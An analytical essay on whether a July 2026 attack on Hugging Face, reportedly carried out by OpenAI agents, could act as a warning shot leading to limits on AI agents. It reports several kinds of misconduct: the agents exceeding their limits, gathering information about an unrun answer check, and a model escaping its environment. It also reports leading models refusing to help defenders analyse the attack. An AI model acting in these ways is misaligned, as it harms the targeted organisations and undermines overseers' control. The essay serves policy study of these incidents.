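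The investigators' findings on the July attack lie somewhere between the two. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had been gathering information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. The public account of the attack also says that software for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. OpenAI could fix that without understanding a model's internals, and the fix would leave the agents' permissions unchanged.

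Outsiders had to depend on OpenAI for all this information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said his company was still investigating.

### A framework for predicting success

In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to more powerful general AI drew up eight conditions for a successful warning shot. They graded several imagined disasters, including a pandemic caused with AI's help and an attack on critical infrastructure, against the first seven conditions and concluded that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response. They were concerned with superintelligence, but the table applies all eight conditions to the July attack to assess whether it could lead to limits on what AI agents may do.

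| Condition | What it requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event could plausibly happen | Met, since it did |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to respond | Probably met for today's agents |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weakly met |
| Sudden | People feel its effects over a short period | Met |
| Unexpected | The audience had not fully predicted it | Met for some officials, less so for voters |
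| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Met, though many blame OpenAI more than its agents |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed |
| Response available | A credible policy already has well-placed supporters | Partly met |

The attack on Hugging Face was less visceral than some ordinary cyberattacks. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued and panic-bought petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The Hugging Face attack didn't disrupt daily life, so its impact depended on how strange it was.

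People who followed AI closely had little reason to be surprised by the attack. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model could break out of the environment it was running in, and in polls taken long before July, most voters had said that AI could get out of control. Even so, the attorneys general thought the attack was unprecedented.

Hardly anyone denied that AI agents had carried out the attack, but people disagreed about whose fault it was. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that saying the AI "went rogue" let the companies blame the model instead of their own experiment. Recorded Future, a security company, made a similar case in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The model and the experiment can both be at fault, but people who mainly blame OpenAI will probably ask for better-run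 tests rather than less freedom for agents everywhere else.

Some responses were available because the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, but existing rules were of little use. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, says in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that most AI regulation doesn't cover systems a company uses only internally.

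The framework has no condition for who reports an incident, which may be an important omission. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July attack got politicians' attention partly because OpenAI itself said it mattered. Anthropic, by contrast, had described Mythos's escapes deep inside a 244-page document.

A long list of requirements also makes failure look more likely than it is. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). But the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a visceral event is more likely to cause a backlash. Some successful warnings don't meet every condition. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led to a law even though reformers had known for years that such deaths were possible.

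### The cost of holding back alone

Even a company that takes an incident seriously may keep its agents' permissions for fear of losing customers to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies split a market worth 20. If only one restricts its agents, it loses 4 to the other. A company that doesn't restrict its agents also expects accidents to cost it c.

| | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
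|---|---|---|
| **Company restricts** | 10 | 6 |
| **Company does not restrict** | 14 − c | 10 − c |

An incident raises both companies' estimate of c, the expected cost of accidents, from 1 to 3. Each still earns more without restrictions, whether its rival restricts (11 instead of 10) or not (7 instead of 6). So neither restricts, just as before the incident, and both earn 7, although both would earn 10 if they restricted together. A company would restrict alone only if its estimate of c rose above 4.

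The best reply is that an incident can still make both companies want a rule that binds them equally. Such a rule would now raise each company's earnings from 7 to 10, whereas before the incident it would have raised them from 9 to 10. This may help explain why the heads of several AI companies supported a slowdown in September. Lawmakers could also raise c directly by making companies pay for the harm their agents do to others, since Hugging Face bore much of the cost of the July attack.

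A common rule also has problems. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the leading companies of wanting complicated safety rules that smaller competitors could not follow. A national rule also does not bind foreign rivals, which is why opponents of American restrictions so often mention China. But companies do sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that the company had begun to see another escape as worse than falling behind.

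### Responses aimed at something else

Much of the technology industry's response to the July attack had little to do with agents' autonomy. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused to help, because studying an attack resembles preparing one. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Recorded Future argued that defenders will need AI agents, but warned that those agents might also exceed their limits.

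So the same attack became an argument for giving some agents more to do. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models instead, and says that if they do, they will have a duty to defend the organisations that can no longer use those models to protect themselves. This dispute, too, is about who may use powerful models rather than how much the models may do without approval.

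One reply is that a measure can limit autonomy without being designed to do so. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa wants controls that sit outside the model and apply regardless of the model's instructions. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity company Trua, wants passwords and keys that are useless to anyone who steals them. Both changes would reduce what an agent could reach, even if companies adopted them only to keep out human hackers.

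A response can also go further than the incident seems to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States reacted to the September 11 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. The example shows that a prepared group can steer the reaction to a disaster, although the Iraq war is a poor model to follow.

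### When incidents become routine

A run of minor incidents might also teach people to ignore a serious one. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this could happen. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for his claims about the company's LaMDA chatbot. People dismiss the first warning because it is clearly unfounded, then dismiss later ones because everyone already "knows" such warnings are foolish, even if the problem has since become real.

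*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several of the many smaller incidents before July 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to do 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. This was front-page news, but the urgency was gone within a month, and the main response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July, a security company described what may have been the first ransomware attack that AI carried out from beginning to end.

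Despite all this, the attack on Hugging Face got a stronger reaction than any of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American policymakers, and there were now enough cases to show a trend. The best reply to the fear of numbness is that repeated incidents can strengthen a case, provided that people see each one as further evidence of the same danger. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that faulty AI systems could guarantee warning shots, so there may be many more incidents.

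The July attack is only a weak test of this reply. It was more serious than most of the earlier incidents, because the agents found and used a previously unknown flaw. Most people had also never heard of the Mexican break-ins or the ransomware attack, so they could hardly have grown used to them. The next attack will be a better test, because far more people have now heard of AI agents breaking into a company on their own.
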